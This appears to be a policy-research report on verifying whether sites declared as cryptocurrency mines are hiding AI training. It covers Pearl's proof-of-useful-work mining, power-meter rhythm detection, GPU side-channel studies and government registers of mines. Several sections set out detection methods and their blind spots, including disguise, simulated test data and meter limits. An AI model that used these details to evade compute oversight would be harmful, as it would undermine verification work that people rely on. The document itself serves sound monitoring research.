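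The ceiling on mining income has risen since the summer. EconoTimes' *Pearl Leads Listed Crypto Gainers With an 8.45% Rise to $1.79* (2026) reports Pearl's price on 7 November. On Suprnova's schedule, the reward should have fallen to about 2,200 coins a block by then, which makes the total payout about $1.75 million a day. At 5 cents per kWh, that could pay for 1,460 MW of continuous power. A verifier checking a November claim would need the network's hashrate for the same dates, since the July figure could be far too low.

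### Data-centre chips as a mining investment

Data-centre GPUs are a poor choice for mining most coins because much of their price pays for features that mining doesn't use. An H100 costs something like $25,000, and its memory could support at most about 409 million Ethash hashes a second. At that speed and MiningBoard's rate, it would earn 86 cents a day and use 84 cents of electricity at 5 cents per kWh, leaving a profit of two cents a day.

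Pearl makes much better use of the H100, because mining it relies on matrix multiplication, which the chip does best. MiningBoard lists the H100 NVL, a version that fits in an ordinary server slot, as the most profitable Pearl miner, earning $10.83 a day after electricity costs at 10 cents per kWh. MiningBoard's *How to mine Pearl coin* lists the RTX 5090, a top gaming card, at 305 TH/s. At the site's listed rate of 2.27 cents a day per TH/s, that card would earn about $5.50 a day after electricity costs.

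If the H100 costs $25,000 and the RTX 5090 costs $3,000, the H100 takes more than six years to earn back its price and the RTX 5090 takes about 18 months. Both estimates assume constant income, but income has not been constant. Tom's Hardware's *New AI compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026) reported that a tracker had listed the RTX 5090 at about $33.80 a day in revenue. At the later MiningBoard rate, the card brings in less than $7 a day.

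The owner of an H100 can also rent it to AI customers. On 31 May, the cheapest H100 on the rental site vast.ai cost $1.47 an hour and the median was $4.18, according to Basu. Mining Pearl brought in about $1.63 an hour at the time. An owner who found a customer at the median price would have earned more than twice as much by renting.

A claim to mine with thousands of H100s therefore implies that the owner either bought them mainly for something else or made a very risky bet on one coin. The chips might be idle between AI contracts. They might also lack the fast network that training customers want. *Pearl (PRL)* (Philpot, 2026) quotes a GPU salesman at the mining company Luxor, who considers such chips the natural hardware for Pearl because they have little place in the AI rental market. Luxor sells GPUs and published the article, so it has an interest in finding uses for them, but the argument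 makes sense because Pearl mining needs little memory or storage and no expensive network between servers.

If the operator says that its GPUs are mining because they are unsuitable for training, an inspector can easily check this by looking at how the GPUs are connected. Training-grade switches and cabling between the racks contradict that explanation, and the operator would have to explain why it paid for a network that mining does not need.

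Finding H100s at a site does not by itself show that a mining claim is false. Philpot reports that Pearl's official pool charges a 20% fee and accepts only H100s and the later H200s. In Basu's sample of 8,012 machines at a different pool, about 3.6% had hashrates typical of data-centre chips. Basu inferred the type of GPU from the hashrate, so a machine that combined several cheaper cards could have been counted as one data-centre chip.

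### How mining can produce useful work

Pearl uses proof of useful work, in which the computation that secures the coin is also meant to be useful in its own right. Cryptographers had wanted such a system for decades. It is hard to design because miners must be able to choose useful tasks without being able to pick easy ones.

Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, proposed a scheme based on multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers used in AI training and inference. Weinstein now runs Pearl Research Labs, the company that built Pearl. In its simplest form, the scheme works as follows:

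1. The miner chooses two matrices, *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns. They could come from an AI model. The network supplies a fresh random seed, so the miner cannot do the work in advance.
2. The miner hashes the seed together with *A* and *B*, and uses the result to generate two matrices of noise, *E* and *F*. Because the noise depends on *A* and *B*, changing either matrix changes the noise.
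3. The miner adds the noise and multiplies (*A* + *E*) by (*B* + *F*). The software does this in small square blocks, adding up partial results as it goes.
4. The miner hashes the partial results. If the hash falls below a target, the miner has a valid proof of work.
5. The miner removes the noise to recover *A* × *B*, the answer it wanted in the first place.

The last step uses the identity

*A* × *B* = (*A* + *E*) × (*B* + *F*) − *A* × *F* − *E* × (*B* + *F*).

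With ordinary random noise, computing the two terms to subtract would take two more full multiplications, so a miner doing useful work would need three times as much computation as one who only wanted the proof. Komargodski and colleagues avoid this by making the noise low-rank. Each noise matrix is the product of a tall, thin matrix with *r* columns and a short, wide one with *r* rows, where *r* is much smaller than *n*. Multiplying by these two matrices one after the other takes little computation.

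Generating and removing the noise takes about 6*n*²*r* multiplications, compared with *n*³ for the main product, so the overhead is about 6*r* ÷ *n*, not counting the hashing. Basu's tests on Pearl used *r* = 128. At that value, the overhead would be about 2% for matrices with 40,000 rows and columns, a size that Komargodski and colleagues give for large language models. For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, it would be about 19%.

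Because the noise is low-rank, a miner who only had to hash the final answer could set *A* and *B* to zero and quickly multiply the noise alone. The scheme therefore hashes the partial results. Each small block of noise looks random, and Komargodski and colleagues conjecture that nobody can compute all the partial results much faster than by doing the whole multiplication. If they are right, using matrices of zeros takes about as much work as using any others.

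The scheme proves that the miner multiplied matrices, but not that anyone needed the result. The miner chooses the matrices, and the definition allows the task to stay private.

### What Pearl's miners compute

According to Philpot, Pearl launched on 27 April 2026. Basu put the network's hash rate at 24 EH/s at the end of May, and Kryptex's July figure was nearly twice that. MiningBoard lists one other coin, NOCK, that uses Pearl's algorithm.

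Basu concludes that the Pearl network produced no useful AI computation. Pearl's software checks that the numbers in the matrices are in the permitted range, that the miner multiplied the matrices correctly and that the hash meets the target, but not where the matrices came from. Basu wrote a program that multiplied random matrices, and a pool accepted all 44 of the shares reported in the study. The standard mining program also appeared to use random numbers. Basu found thousands of pieces of text in it related to mining and none related to common AI software.

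The evidence that no AI work takes place at all is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because it comes from one mining program and one pool with about 21% of the hashrate. Basu acknowledges that a developer could remove or disguise such text. Still, Philpot also finds that most of the work has no buyer, and 方 (2026), in *Pearl 區塊鏈整合 AI 推論 挖礦獎勵透過 PoUW 模式提供算力*, reports that this was still the case in early analyses cited that September. Basu estimates that running real inference would reduce a miner's hashrate by 10 to 30%, so a miner without AI customers has good reason not to run it.

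The exception may be Together AI, a company that sells AI computing. In May it began offering a version of Google's Gemma 4 model at more than 25% below the usual price, with Pearl coins making up the difference. Philpot describes this as mining from genuine inference. Basu argues that Together AI's own GPUs do the inference separately and the coins only subsidise it. Basu does not present measurements from Together AI's machines, so outsiders would find it hard to settle the disagreement.

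Training could eventually produce coins too. Pearl's original version works on small whole numbers, which suit some kinds of inference but are unusual in training. 方 reports that Pearl's developers announced a version for 8-bit floating-point numbers on 14 September. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in that format, so the new version removes one practical obstacle to mining while training. It should also roughly double the hashrate of compatible chips, so a verifier converting Pearl's hashrate to megawatts needs to know which version a site uses.

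### When the mining claim is true

At a Bitcoin mine, the verifier can rule out AI by showing that mining accounts for all the power. At a site that mines Pearl, mining could account for all the power even if every GPU was also training a model. If all the work of the 20,000 H100s in Parshall's two-year run also counted as mining, they would produce up to 12 EH/s, about a quarter of the network's hash rate in July. The shares would be genuine, and the pool would pay for them.

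The income ceiling is also less useful here. A post in the forum thread *New paper on proof of usable work* (2025) treats this kind of mining as a by-product of matrix multiplication that people would do anyway. If AI customers already pay for the electricity, the operator can keep mining however little the coin is worth.

A treaty inspector needs to know which model the site computed, if any, and whether it was training that model or only running it. Memory use is a first clue. When Basu ran mining software with random matrices, it used 2.7 to 3.7 gigabytes of a GPU's memory and kept the processor almost constantly busy. Basu expects inference on a comparable scale to need 16 to 40 gigabytes for the model and to move much more data in and out of memory. A GPU that is only mining should not have its memory full of something else. However, a small model might not stand out, and a memory reading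 covers only the time of the inspection.

Some designs would record a description of the model on the block chain. *A Proof of Useful Work for Artificial Intelligence on the Blockchain* (Lihu, Du and colleagues, 2020) proposes a coin whose miners train models for paying clients. The client publishes a description of the model, the training settings and hashes of the data. Each training step gives the miner a chance to win a block, and other computers check a winning step by running it again. An inspector could read the model's size and type from the block chain and estimate how much computing its training required. The drawbacks are that checking a block takes far more work than computing a single hash, and clients have to publish details that many AI companies keep secret.

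Pearl's proofs could help an inspector who had the operator's cooperation, even though Pearl does not publish the model. Before multiplying, the miner commits to its matrices by hashing them, so it cannot substitute different ones later. Basu notes that every block of the multiplication has the same chance of winning, whatever numbers it contains. The winning blocks are therefore a random sample of everything the miner multiplied.

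Suppose the operator says that its GPUs run a particular published model while they mine. The inspector picks 1,000 shares at random and asks for the matrices used to produce them. If all the matrices match the declared model, the inspector can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the mined computation came from anything else. In a 100 MW hall of H100s, that share of the computation is equivalent to the output of about 220 chips. The dates of the shares would help to distinguish inference from training, because training keeps changing a model's weights, while inference leaves them the same.

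This check would cover only the computing that produced shares, so the inspector would also need compute accounting to show that the GPUs had no time for other work. The operator would have to store a great many matrices. If the operator used its own model, it would also have to reveal parts of that model to the inspector or an auditor both sides trusted.

A checker could also repeat some of the work. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, note that checking an AI model's answer takes about as much computation as producing it, and that two honest runs on different hardware may not match exactly. They propose a market in which independent GPU owners run models for customers and auditors repeat a few jobs chosen at random. An owner caught using a different model loses all the pay the market is still holding. If an audit catches 90% of cheating and the market holds a week's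 pay, they calculate that about one audit per owner every three days would make cheating unprofitable.

Their calculation assumes that an owner gains no more from cheating on a job than the job pays. Someone secretly training a valuable model could gain far more than a week's mining income, so the threat of losing that income would be a weak deterrent. The audits also depend on a customer who ordered a particular model and wants to know whether it was delivered. At a site that hides a training run, the customer and the operator may be the same company, and an outside inspector would have to decide which jobs to check.

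## What a site's load over time can show

Changes in a site's power use over time can help test a mining claim, but a monthly electricity bill gives only the average. Over hours, many mines switch off when electricity is expensive, while most AI sites keep running. Over seconds, a large training run makes a site's power use rise and fall regularly, whereas thousands of independent mining machines should add up to an almost steady load.

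Existing meters are suitable only for the slower comparison. Parshall estimates that about 85% of American commercial meters record electricity use every 15 minutes or every hour, and a rhythm that repeats every second doesn't show up in a 15-minute average.

### Which sites switch off when power is expensive

At the hashprice of 6 December 2026, an S21 that buys power at the market price should stop when that price passes its break-even point of $45 per megawatt-hour. An AI cloud provider would lose far more by stopping, because TheEnergyMag estimates that the median one takes in about 21 times that $45 per megawatt-hour. AI hosts also usually promise near-constant service.

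Texas has some of the best measurements of how mines behave, because its large customers can face market prices directly. *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners* (Majumder, 2026) analysed hourly mining load in three zones of the Texas grid in 2021 and 2022, focusing on noon to 7 p.m. from June to September. After allowing for the weather and the industry's growth, Majumder found that mines cut their load in those hours by about 9% in 2021 and about 39% in 2022.

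Part of the reason is that Texas bases a large customer's transmission charges for the following year on its electricity use at the grid's summer peaks, so a mine can save a lot of money by switching off for a few hours.

The market price of electricity has a separate effect. Mining load stayed near its maximum while the price was low and began to fall once the price passed a threshold, which was higher when mining was more profitable. Above the threshold, a 10% rise in the electricity price reduced mining load by about 5% when the hashprice was at the 25th percentile, by about 3% at the median, and by almost nothing at the 75th percentile.

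A mine that kept running through an electricity price spike in a profitable month may have been behaving normally. The same behaviour would be harder to explain in December 2026, when the hashprice was about an eighth of the $0.15 a day per TH/s that Majumder's calculations use as a reference. Newer machines need less electricity per hash, but that offsets only part of the fall.

The Texas figures describe whole zones, each with several mining companies. A 39% fall could mean that every mine cut its load by that much, or that some shut down while others ran normally. *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets* (2024) cites a report by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, that mines responded differently to the same circumstances. ERCOT had also found that mines of 75 MW or more submitted bids that did not vary with the price within a settlement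 interval, the short period for which the market calculates one price. A steady load is therefore weak evidence against a mining claim, even in Texas.

Repeated cuts in load are better evidence for a mining claim, though they don't prove it. *High Resolution Modeling and Analysis of Cryptocurrency Mining's Impact on Power Grids* (2022) includes a week of real load data from mines in Ward County, Texas, in July 2022, when the mines repeatedly adjusted their demand.

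A mine may also cut its load to support the grid, regardless of the current electricity price. *Modeling and Analysis of Utilizing Cryptocurrency Mining for Demand Flexibility* (2022) describes how Texas mines can sell emergency reserves to the grid. In the largest programme, a relay disconnects the load automatically if the grid's frequency drops, or staff switch it off at ten minutes' notice. A verifier could compare a site's cuts with the grid operator's record of these events.

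Training, by contrast, is a large and relatively firm industrial load, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems of AI sites, because thousands of chips run at or near their rated power for days or months. The review notes that a site's power can still drop towards an idle level of 20 to 25% within seconds and recover just as quickly, but an hourly meter would average out most of these dips.

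AI sites can also draw less from the grid when it is short of power. A site with backup generators may switch to them and keep its computers working.

Price records are most useful when the operator has said which machines it owns. Suppose the operator of the half-converted mine blames its low hashrate on old machines. If that is true, the machines should stop whenever the market price of electricity passes their break-even point, which was about $23 per megawatt-hour in December. If the site instead draws a steady 80 MW through a week at $50, that would count against the explanation, unless the site has a fixed-price contract and cannot resell the power.

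### The rhythm of a training run

In each step of conventional training, the chips use less power while they exchange corrections to the model and wait for the slowest chip to finish. Because they all do this at the same time, the whole site's power draw falls and rises with every step, about once a second.

Each mining machine tests its own headers without waiting for the others, so the work gives the machines no reason to raise and lower their power draw together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, explain that when *N* devices share a meter, their combined fluctuation grows roughly as √*N* if they fluctuate independently and as *N* if they fluctuate in step. The paper discusses GPUs, but the same arithmetic should apply to mining ASICs.

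Suppose the power of each S21 in a 100 MW mine varies at random by 5%, or 175 watts. The total power of the mine's roughly 28,600 machines would then vary by about 30 kilowatts, or 0.03%. Now suppose 20,000 H100s are training one model, and each chip's power drops by 30% of its 700-watt rating during an exchange. Their combined power would swing by about 4.2 MW every second.

Kimpson and colleagues take the 30% from published measurements. The 5% is only an assumption, because none of the detection studies recorded a working Bitcoin mine.

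### Detecting training at the site's meter

Kimpson and colleagues wanted to detect training at a site whose operator has declared only inference. They simulated the site's power use because they had no recordings from a real data centre.

- **Training:** The computing phase takes up 55 to 80% of each step, and power drops by about 30% for the rest. There are between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second, and the rate can drift.
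- **Inference:** Power fluctuates strongly but has no fixed rhythm, because the servers keep adding and removing customers' requests.
- **Other work:** In both cases, the main workload accounts for 90% of the peak power. Smaller training jobs account for the rest.

Drift makes detection difficult. A simple test looks for a strong signal at one fixed frequency, and it fails once the steps speed up or slow down. Kimpson and colleagues instead used Viterbi tracking, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a signal as its frequency changes. It works as follows:

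1. The software divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. It finds the path through the frames that stays on the strongest frequencies without jumping around too much.
4. It reports training if the path scores higher than 99% of simulated sites that run inference as their main workload.

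The score is

score = (total strength along the path − total penalty for frequency changes) ÷ number of frames,

where the strength at each point is the logarithm of how far the signal exceeds the median for that frame. The penalty is one unit for each change of a sixteenth of a cycle per second.

When the operator did not try to hide the training, this method detected every run with a steady rhythm and 96% of runs with the largest drift, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The better of the two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

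A 1% rate would still mean about three false alarms a day if the verifier judged every five-minute window separately. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive windows, and their test raised a false alarm on only three of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

The meter can be fairly simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Many meters filter out fast variations before taking a reading, and one with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second. The verifier also has to control the meter, and has to know what equipment lies between it and the chips because some power equipment weakens the signal. Parshall finds that the rhythm is detectable even upstream of the site's own meter, so a utility could in principle look for it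 too.

The study's main weakness is that all its test data are simulated. The training model is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference model themselves and have not checked it against a real site. They did not simulate a mine, so the 96% and the 1% do not apply directly to a mining claim. A verifier would have to set a new threshold using recordings from mines.

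The method also detects a rhythm rather than training itself. In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues tried more elaborate classifiers on five simulated loads that involved no training, including a regular stream of inference requests and a power controller that kept switching between two levels. The classifiers mistook each of the five for training at least 97% of the time.

### Measurements on single GPUs

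Other researchers have measured real GPUs in much more detail than a site's meter can provide. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a data-centre GPU, and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 25 non-AI workloads and the training and inference of 17 language models.

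Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that weren't in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a drop in current at the end of a step, when the GPU updates the model and its speed depends mainly on its memory.

None of the 25 non-AI workloads was a mining program. Most were short standard operations, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and multiplying matrices, and one was an idle GPU.

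In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the sensors built into GPUs, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar figures once a second. They carried out 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, and their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. A verifier could use this method only if the chips protected their readings from tampering, because the operator controls the software that reports them.

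Rahman and Tajdari included 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining, but the paper doesn't name the coin or the mining software, or give a separate accuracy for mining. The classifier mistook 3.1% of the non-training data for training. Mining made up about 7% of the non-training runs, so if the runs were of similar length, the classifier could have mistaken nearly half of the mining data for training without exceeding that rate.

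The approach in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) suits a mining claim better because its monitor needs no examples of training. Kimpson fitted the monitor to recordings of the declared work, and it flags anything that looks different.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200, with inference and idle time as the declared work. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a day of continuous tests, it detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but only about half an hour of that was inference, which is too little to establish how often a busy site would cause false alarms.

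The method depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. A verifier would notice that mistake immediately, but if the recordings contain some training, the monitor may later accept training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions and check the monitor with known examples of training.

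Kimpson's non-AI workloads did not include mining software either. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time these workloads ran, correctly, since they were not part of the declared work. An alarm from this kind of monitor is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that anyone was training a model.

*Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (Benda, Kurshan and Franzon, 2026) compared six workloads on L40S GPUs. One was a "proxy miner", a program meant to imitate mining but built on the same matrix-multiplication routine as the training workload. It drew 87 watts, a quarter of the training workload's power, while the GPU reported that its processor was not in use. Basu found that mining Pearl keeps the processor almost constantly busy, so the proxy is a poor guide to at least that coin.

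| Study | What it measured | Main result | Real mining software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power at a site's meter | Detected at least 96% of unconcealed training runs | No |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current of one H200 | 97% accuracy | No |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in sensors of nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 36 mining runs, software not named |
| Kimpson | Current of one H200 | Flagged at least 99.9% of training windows | No |
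| Benda and colleagues | Built-in sensors of L40S GPUs | Six workloads with distinct readings | No, a proxy |

Several of these studies also tested cases where the operator tries to disguise training. In those tests, disguise sometimes made detection less reliable, but it usually made the training slower or more expensive.

### Is a mine easier to check than an inference site?

Training is probably easier to distinguish from Bitcoin mining than from inference. No experiment has tested this, so the claim rests on how mining and inference differ. The load from inference varies with customers' requests, and some inference, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, may repeat in a cycle that resembles training. A Bitcoin machine does the same work all day, regardless of customer demand.

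A mine also has fewer normal states to record. A company that serves many AI models would have to record every model to use a monitor like Kimpson's. The operator of a Bitcoin mine might need to record its machines only at full speed, at any lower-power settings, while starting up and while idle. The verifier could count the mine's shares during the recordings to confirm that the machines were hashing.

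The argument holds only if the mining machines' power use varies independently. It could vary together, because the machines share a power supply and often a cooling system, and their pool may send them all new work at the same moment. If every machine in the 100 MW mine varied by 5% together, the total would vary by 5 MW instead of 30 kW. That is more than the training run's 4.2 MW swing.

Slow changes would matter little, because the detector ignores any cycle longer than about three seconds. But a pump or fan controller that cycled once a second could cause false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues found that the power-control system in a real GPU produced a roughly similar signal, at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second. Researchers could find out how common such signals are by taking fast readings for a few weeks at several mines with no AI hardware.

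GPU mines are likely to be harder to check. Pearl mining relies on the same matrix multiplication as AI, so measurements of a single chip could be misleading. The site's meter may be more useful, because a large training run needs its GPUs to work in step, which gives the site's load a rhythm, whereas each GPU can mine on its own. However, if an operator mined Pearl as a by-product of training, the rhythm would appear even though the mining claim was true.

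A fast meter is better at casting doubt on a mining claim than at confirming one. A steady reading does not confirm mining, because simulated inference, like mining, has no fixed rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues designed their method only for training in which the chips work in step.

### When miners and AI servers share a meter

Miners add a lot of power to a shared meter, but that power may not vary much. A constant load doesn't affect detection in Kimpson and colleagues' analysis, which considers only how the power varies. Their classifiers also detected every simulated training run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work. This suggests that they could detect training at a site split evenly between mining and AI, although that unrelated work was not mining.

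A small cluster in a large mine would be harder to detect. If 1,000 H100s were training a model inside a 100 MW mine, their power would swing by about 210 kilowatts, or 0.2% of the site's load. According to Parshall, the best billing meters are accurate to 0.1%, and other common types to 0.2% or 0.5%. But a meter can often measure changes more precisely than the total. Parshall compared two meters on the Caltech campus, each rated accurate to 0.5%, and found they agreed to within about 0.02% of the load.

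A 0.2% swing is ten times that disagreement, so detection seems possible. It would still depend on whether a meter could be as precise when taking several readings a second on a 100 MW supply, and on how much the mine's own power varied. Metering each hall separately would help, because the same swing would be about 1% of a 20 MW hall's load.

At the half-converted mine, a verifier would want both fast and hourly records. If all 29,000 H100s in its AI halls are training one model, the site's power should swing by about 6 MW every second, which would be hard to explain at a genuine mine. If the chips are serving customers instead, the fast meter might record nothing unusual. The hourly record could still reveal the AI halls if, as in the storm example, they kept drawing 40 MW after the miners had switched off.

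## What authorities know about mining sites, and how they have tested claims

A verifier has to know that a mine exists before checking its meter, and would normally start with a government register. The American registers exist mainly to help officials plan the electricity grid. They record where mines are and how much power they may draw, but the officials who compile them do not have to check what the machines are computing.

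### The American count of 137 mines

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), which compiles the US government's energy statistics, had no official list of cryptocurrency mines. According to EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), its analysts searched trade publications, company accounts, news articles and the internet. They also read letters from mining companies to members of Congress, who had asked the companies in 2022 how much electricity their sites used.

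The analysts identified 137 mines. They knew the maximum power of 101 of them, and the locations of only 52 of those 101. The 101 mines total 10,275 MW, an average of about 102 MW each. The other 36 mines would add an unknown amount.

Almost all of this information came from the companies or from journalists writing about them. If a company called its site a mine and the trade press repeated the claim, the site could be listed as a mine. A listing is therefore evidence only that someone claimed the site was a mine.

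The EIA did have independent figures for a few sites, because American power plants report how much electricity they generate. At five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, generation rose sharply from 2021, when miners moved in, and the plants used a growing share of their output on site. Analysts could confirm from these figures that something large had started running, but not that it was mining, because AI servers would have caused the same rise. They knew the sites were mines only from press articles and company reports.

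National totals are too rough to help check a single site. The EIA estimated that American Bitcoin mining used between 25 and 91 terawatt-hours in 2023. The difference equals a constant load of about 7,500 MW, more than 200 times the power of Parshall's two-year training run.

The EIA notes that mining operators often stack their machines in shipping containers and move them to wherever electricity is cheaper. A list of mines can therefore go out of date even if none of them converts to AI.

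### A survey that lasted about a month

In January 2024 the EIA obtained emergency permission to collect better data. It planned to send a questionnaire, Form EIA-862, to mining companies every month from February to July. Blockworks' *US Department of Energy demands consumption stats from bitcoin miners* reports that companies contacted by the EIA had to answer. The White House budget office, which approved the survey, called it "experimental and provisional" and understood that the EIA wanted to develop a permanent one.

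The EIA's survey form asked for each site's location, electricity use and power supplier, and for details of its mining machines and their hashrate. From the answers, the EIA could have looked for sites that used much more electricity than their mining machines needed. Operators would have reported their own figures, but the EIA could have checked the electricity figures against the utilities' records. No other American survey has come as close to testing mining claims across many sites.

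The mining company Riot Platforms and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued in February. They argued that there was no emergency, so the EIA should have consulted the public first, and that the questions would expose confidential business information. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey within days. On 1 March the EIA agreed to withdraw it and to destroy the answers it had received.

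The case ended in an agreement, so no court made a final ruling on whether the government may ask miners these questions. The EIA could have held the usual consultation and tried again. By April 2026 it had not done so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026).

### The new surveys of data centres

In March 2026, EIA (2026) instead announced three voluntary pilot surveys of data centres, covering Texas, Washington State, and Northern Virginia with Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data centre. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren the following month, EIA (2026) said the topics included electricity use, on-site generation, servers and the type of data centre.

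A national survey of data centres could follow in 2027. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes the proposal, an annual questionnaire (Form EIA-872) for every data centre whose computing equipment is designed to use at least 1 MW. The EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year. Its notice leaves open whether companies would have to answer. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

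It is unclear whether a mine would count as a data centre. The EIA's letter to Warren defines a data centre as a building, or a distinct part of one, that mainly houses servers and related equipment. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) gives a similar definition for the new form. Neither definition mentions mines, and a Bitcoin ASIC is not a server in the usual sense.

If the EIA's form leaves out mines, an operator who says that a site is a mine will have nothing to file. If the form includes them, the operator will have to report the site's electricity use whether it is a mine or an AI data centre. At a half-converted mine, the AI halls should count as a data centre even if the mining halls do not. The EIA could remove the doubt by adding a sentence about mines to the final form.

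Even a complete survey might not help a verifier check a particular site. The EIA would publish only combined figures, under a confidentiality law that generally stops it from giving enforcement agencies answers that identify the respondent. That protection may lead companies to answer more honestly, but it also means a treaty inspector could not get the forms just by asking for them.

Other new rules depend less on what an operator calls its site:

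- **Utility returns.** 商傳媒 reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December 2026 requiring the EIA to add computing sites to Form EIA-861, which utilities fill in.
- **A register of large loads.** Federal regulators have approved a requirement, which covers the PJM grid in the eastern United States, for utilities to report customers that use 50 MW or more.
- **Reliability standards.** Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, describes proposed rules for computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more.

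The reliability standards would treat AI data centres and mines alike, so a large site could not avoid them by describing itself as one rather than the other. But a register built on the same principle would not show whether a site was a mine or an AI data centre. Parshall's 32 MW training run would also fall below the 50 MW threshold unless it was part of a larger site.

Utilities cannot report electricity that they do not supply. The Congressional Research Service describes a draft New York State study of 11 mining operators that together used about 7.7 terawatt-hours of electricity. They generated about a fifth of this, 1.6 terawatt-hours, at their own sites.

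### What Texas asks its mines

Texas requires large mines to register. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Adopting New 16 TAC §25.114*, signed in November 2024, applies to a mine on the main Texas grid if its total load is more than 75 MW and its operator can choose to switch off a load equal to at least 10% of the site's peak demand. A new mine must register within one working day after its electricity supply begins.

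The operator has to provide:

- the names of the company, its parent companies and its principals
- the site's address, its size, a description of its infrastructure, and the name of the property's owner or host
- the number that identifies its electricity connection
- its expected peak load for each of the next five years
- the share of its load that it can interrupt
- its actual peak load and total electricity use in the previous year.

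A company representative must also swear that the information is true and complete. The commission put violations in its most serious class because fines in the least serious class, which are limited to $1,000 a day, might not deter such large companies.

A verifier could use the connection number to compare the declared electricity use with the utility's meter readings. But the operator does not have to list its machines, report a hashrate, or state how much of the power goes to mining. In comments on the draft rule, the company Satoshi Energy asked for a regular process to work out the mining share, but the commission refused. It also refused to limit registration to sites where mining uses at least half the power, because the law sets no such minimum.

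The Texas Utilities Code's *Large Flexible Load Registration*, in its 2026 form, covers any facility that uses electronic equipment to add virtual currency transactions to a distributed ledger. A 100 MW site with 90 MW of AI servers and 10 MW of mining machines that it can switch off would therefore have to register as a mine, and the registration would be truthful even though nine-tenths of the power went to AI.

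The rule requires an operator to file an amendment within 30 days if any of the registered information changes, but it does not specifically require the operator to report a switch from mining to AI. Suppose the 100 MW mine with five halls can switch off all its machines, and the owner converts two halls to AI that must run continuously. The interruptible share would fall from 100% to 60%, and the operator would have to report the new figure but not the reason for the change.

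When the last mining hall closes, the operator can let the registration lapse. Registrations expire on 1 March each year, and the commission's staff have until 31 December to identify those not renewed, then until 31 January to send the list to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. If a mine finished converting just after renewing in March 2026, its registration could remain valid until March 2027, and ERCOT might not receive notice of the lapse until January 2028. The notice would not show whether the site had converted or closed.

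ERCOT would probably hear about such a large conversion sooner. It already sorts requests for new connections by use. In December 2025 it was tracking requests for about 226,000 MW, of which 73% were for data centres and 9% for mines, according to the Congressional Research Service. But these requests describe planned projects, so they may not cover a conversion that uses an existing connection.

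The Texas register is not open to the public. The commission shares it with ERCOT and has promised not to disclose commercially sensitive information unless the law requires it. A treaty inspector or an outside auditor would need official help to use it.

### Sweden's dispute over mines and data centres

The Swedish Tax Agency has had to find out what sites were doing because large tax refunds depended on it. A business that sells taxable services can reclaim the value added tax (VAT) it pays on its purchases. In the agency's view, mining is not a taxable service, because no identifiable customer pays the miner for it. At Sweden's standard rate of 25%, a company that spends 100 million kronor before tax on machines can reclaim 25 million if it sells computing services, but nothing if it mines.

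The agency reviewed 21 companies for 2020 to 2023, concluded that 18 had given misleading or incomplete information, and demanded about 990 million kronor. In a later round, it decided that six companies in the northern town of Boden owed nearly 540 million kronor, or about $56 million. Crowdfund Insider's *Sweden Targets Boden Crypto Miners with Extra Tax Bills* reports that officials accused the operators of using elaborate corporate arrangements to hide that their sites were mainly mines.

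The Swedish National Audit Office's *Poorly prepared initiative on reduced energy tax for data centres* (2022) examined a reduced tax on the electricity that data centres used. It found that tax investigators had trouble establishing who had access to the equipment, what business was going on and how much electricity it used, even though they could demand company records. A verifier checking a mining claim would need the same three facts.

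The Energy Mag's *Swedish Tax Scrutiny Shadows Crypto Miners' Pivot to AI* covers two disputes that show how much can depend on the meaning of a description. One involves HIVE, a Canadian mining company, and the other involves Northern Data, a German company that moved from mining into AI computing.

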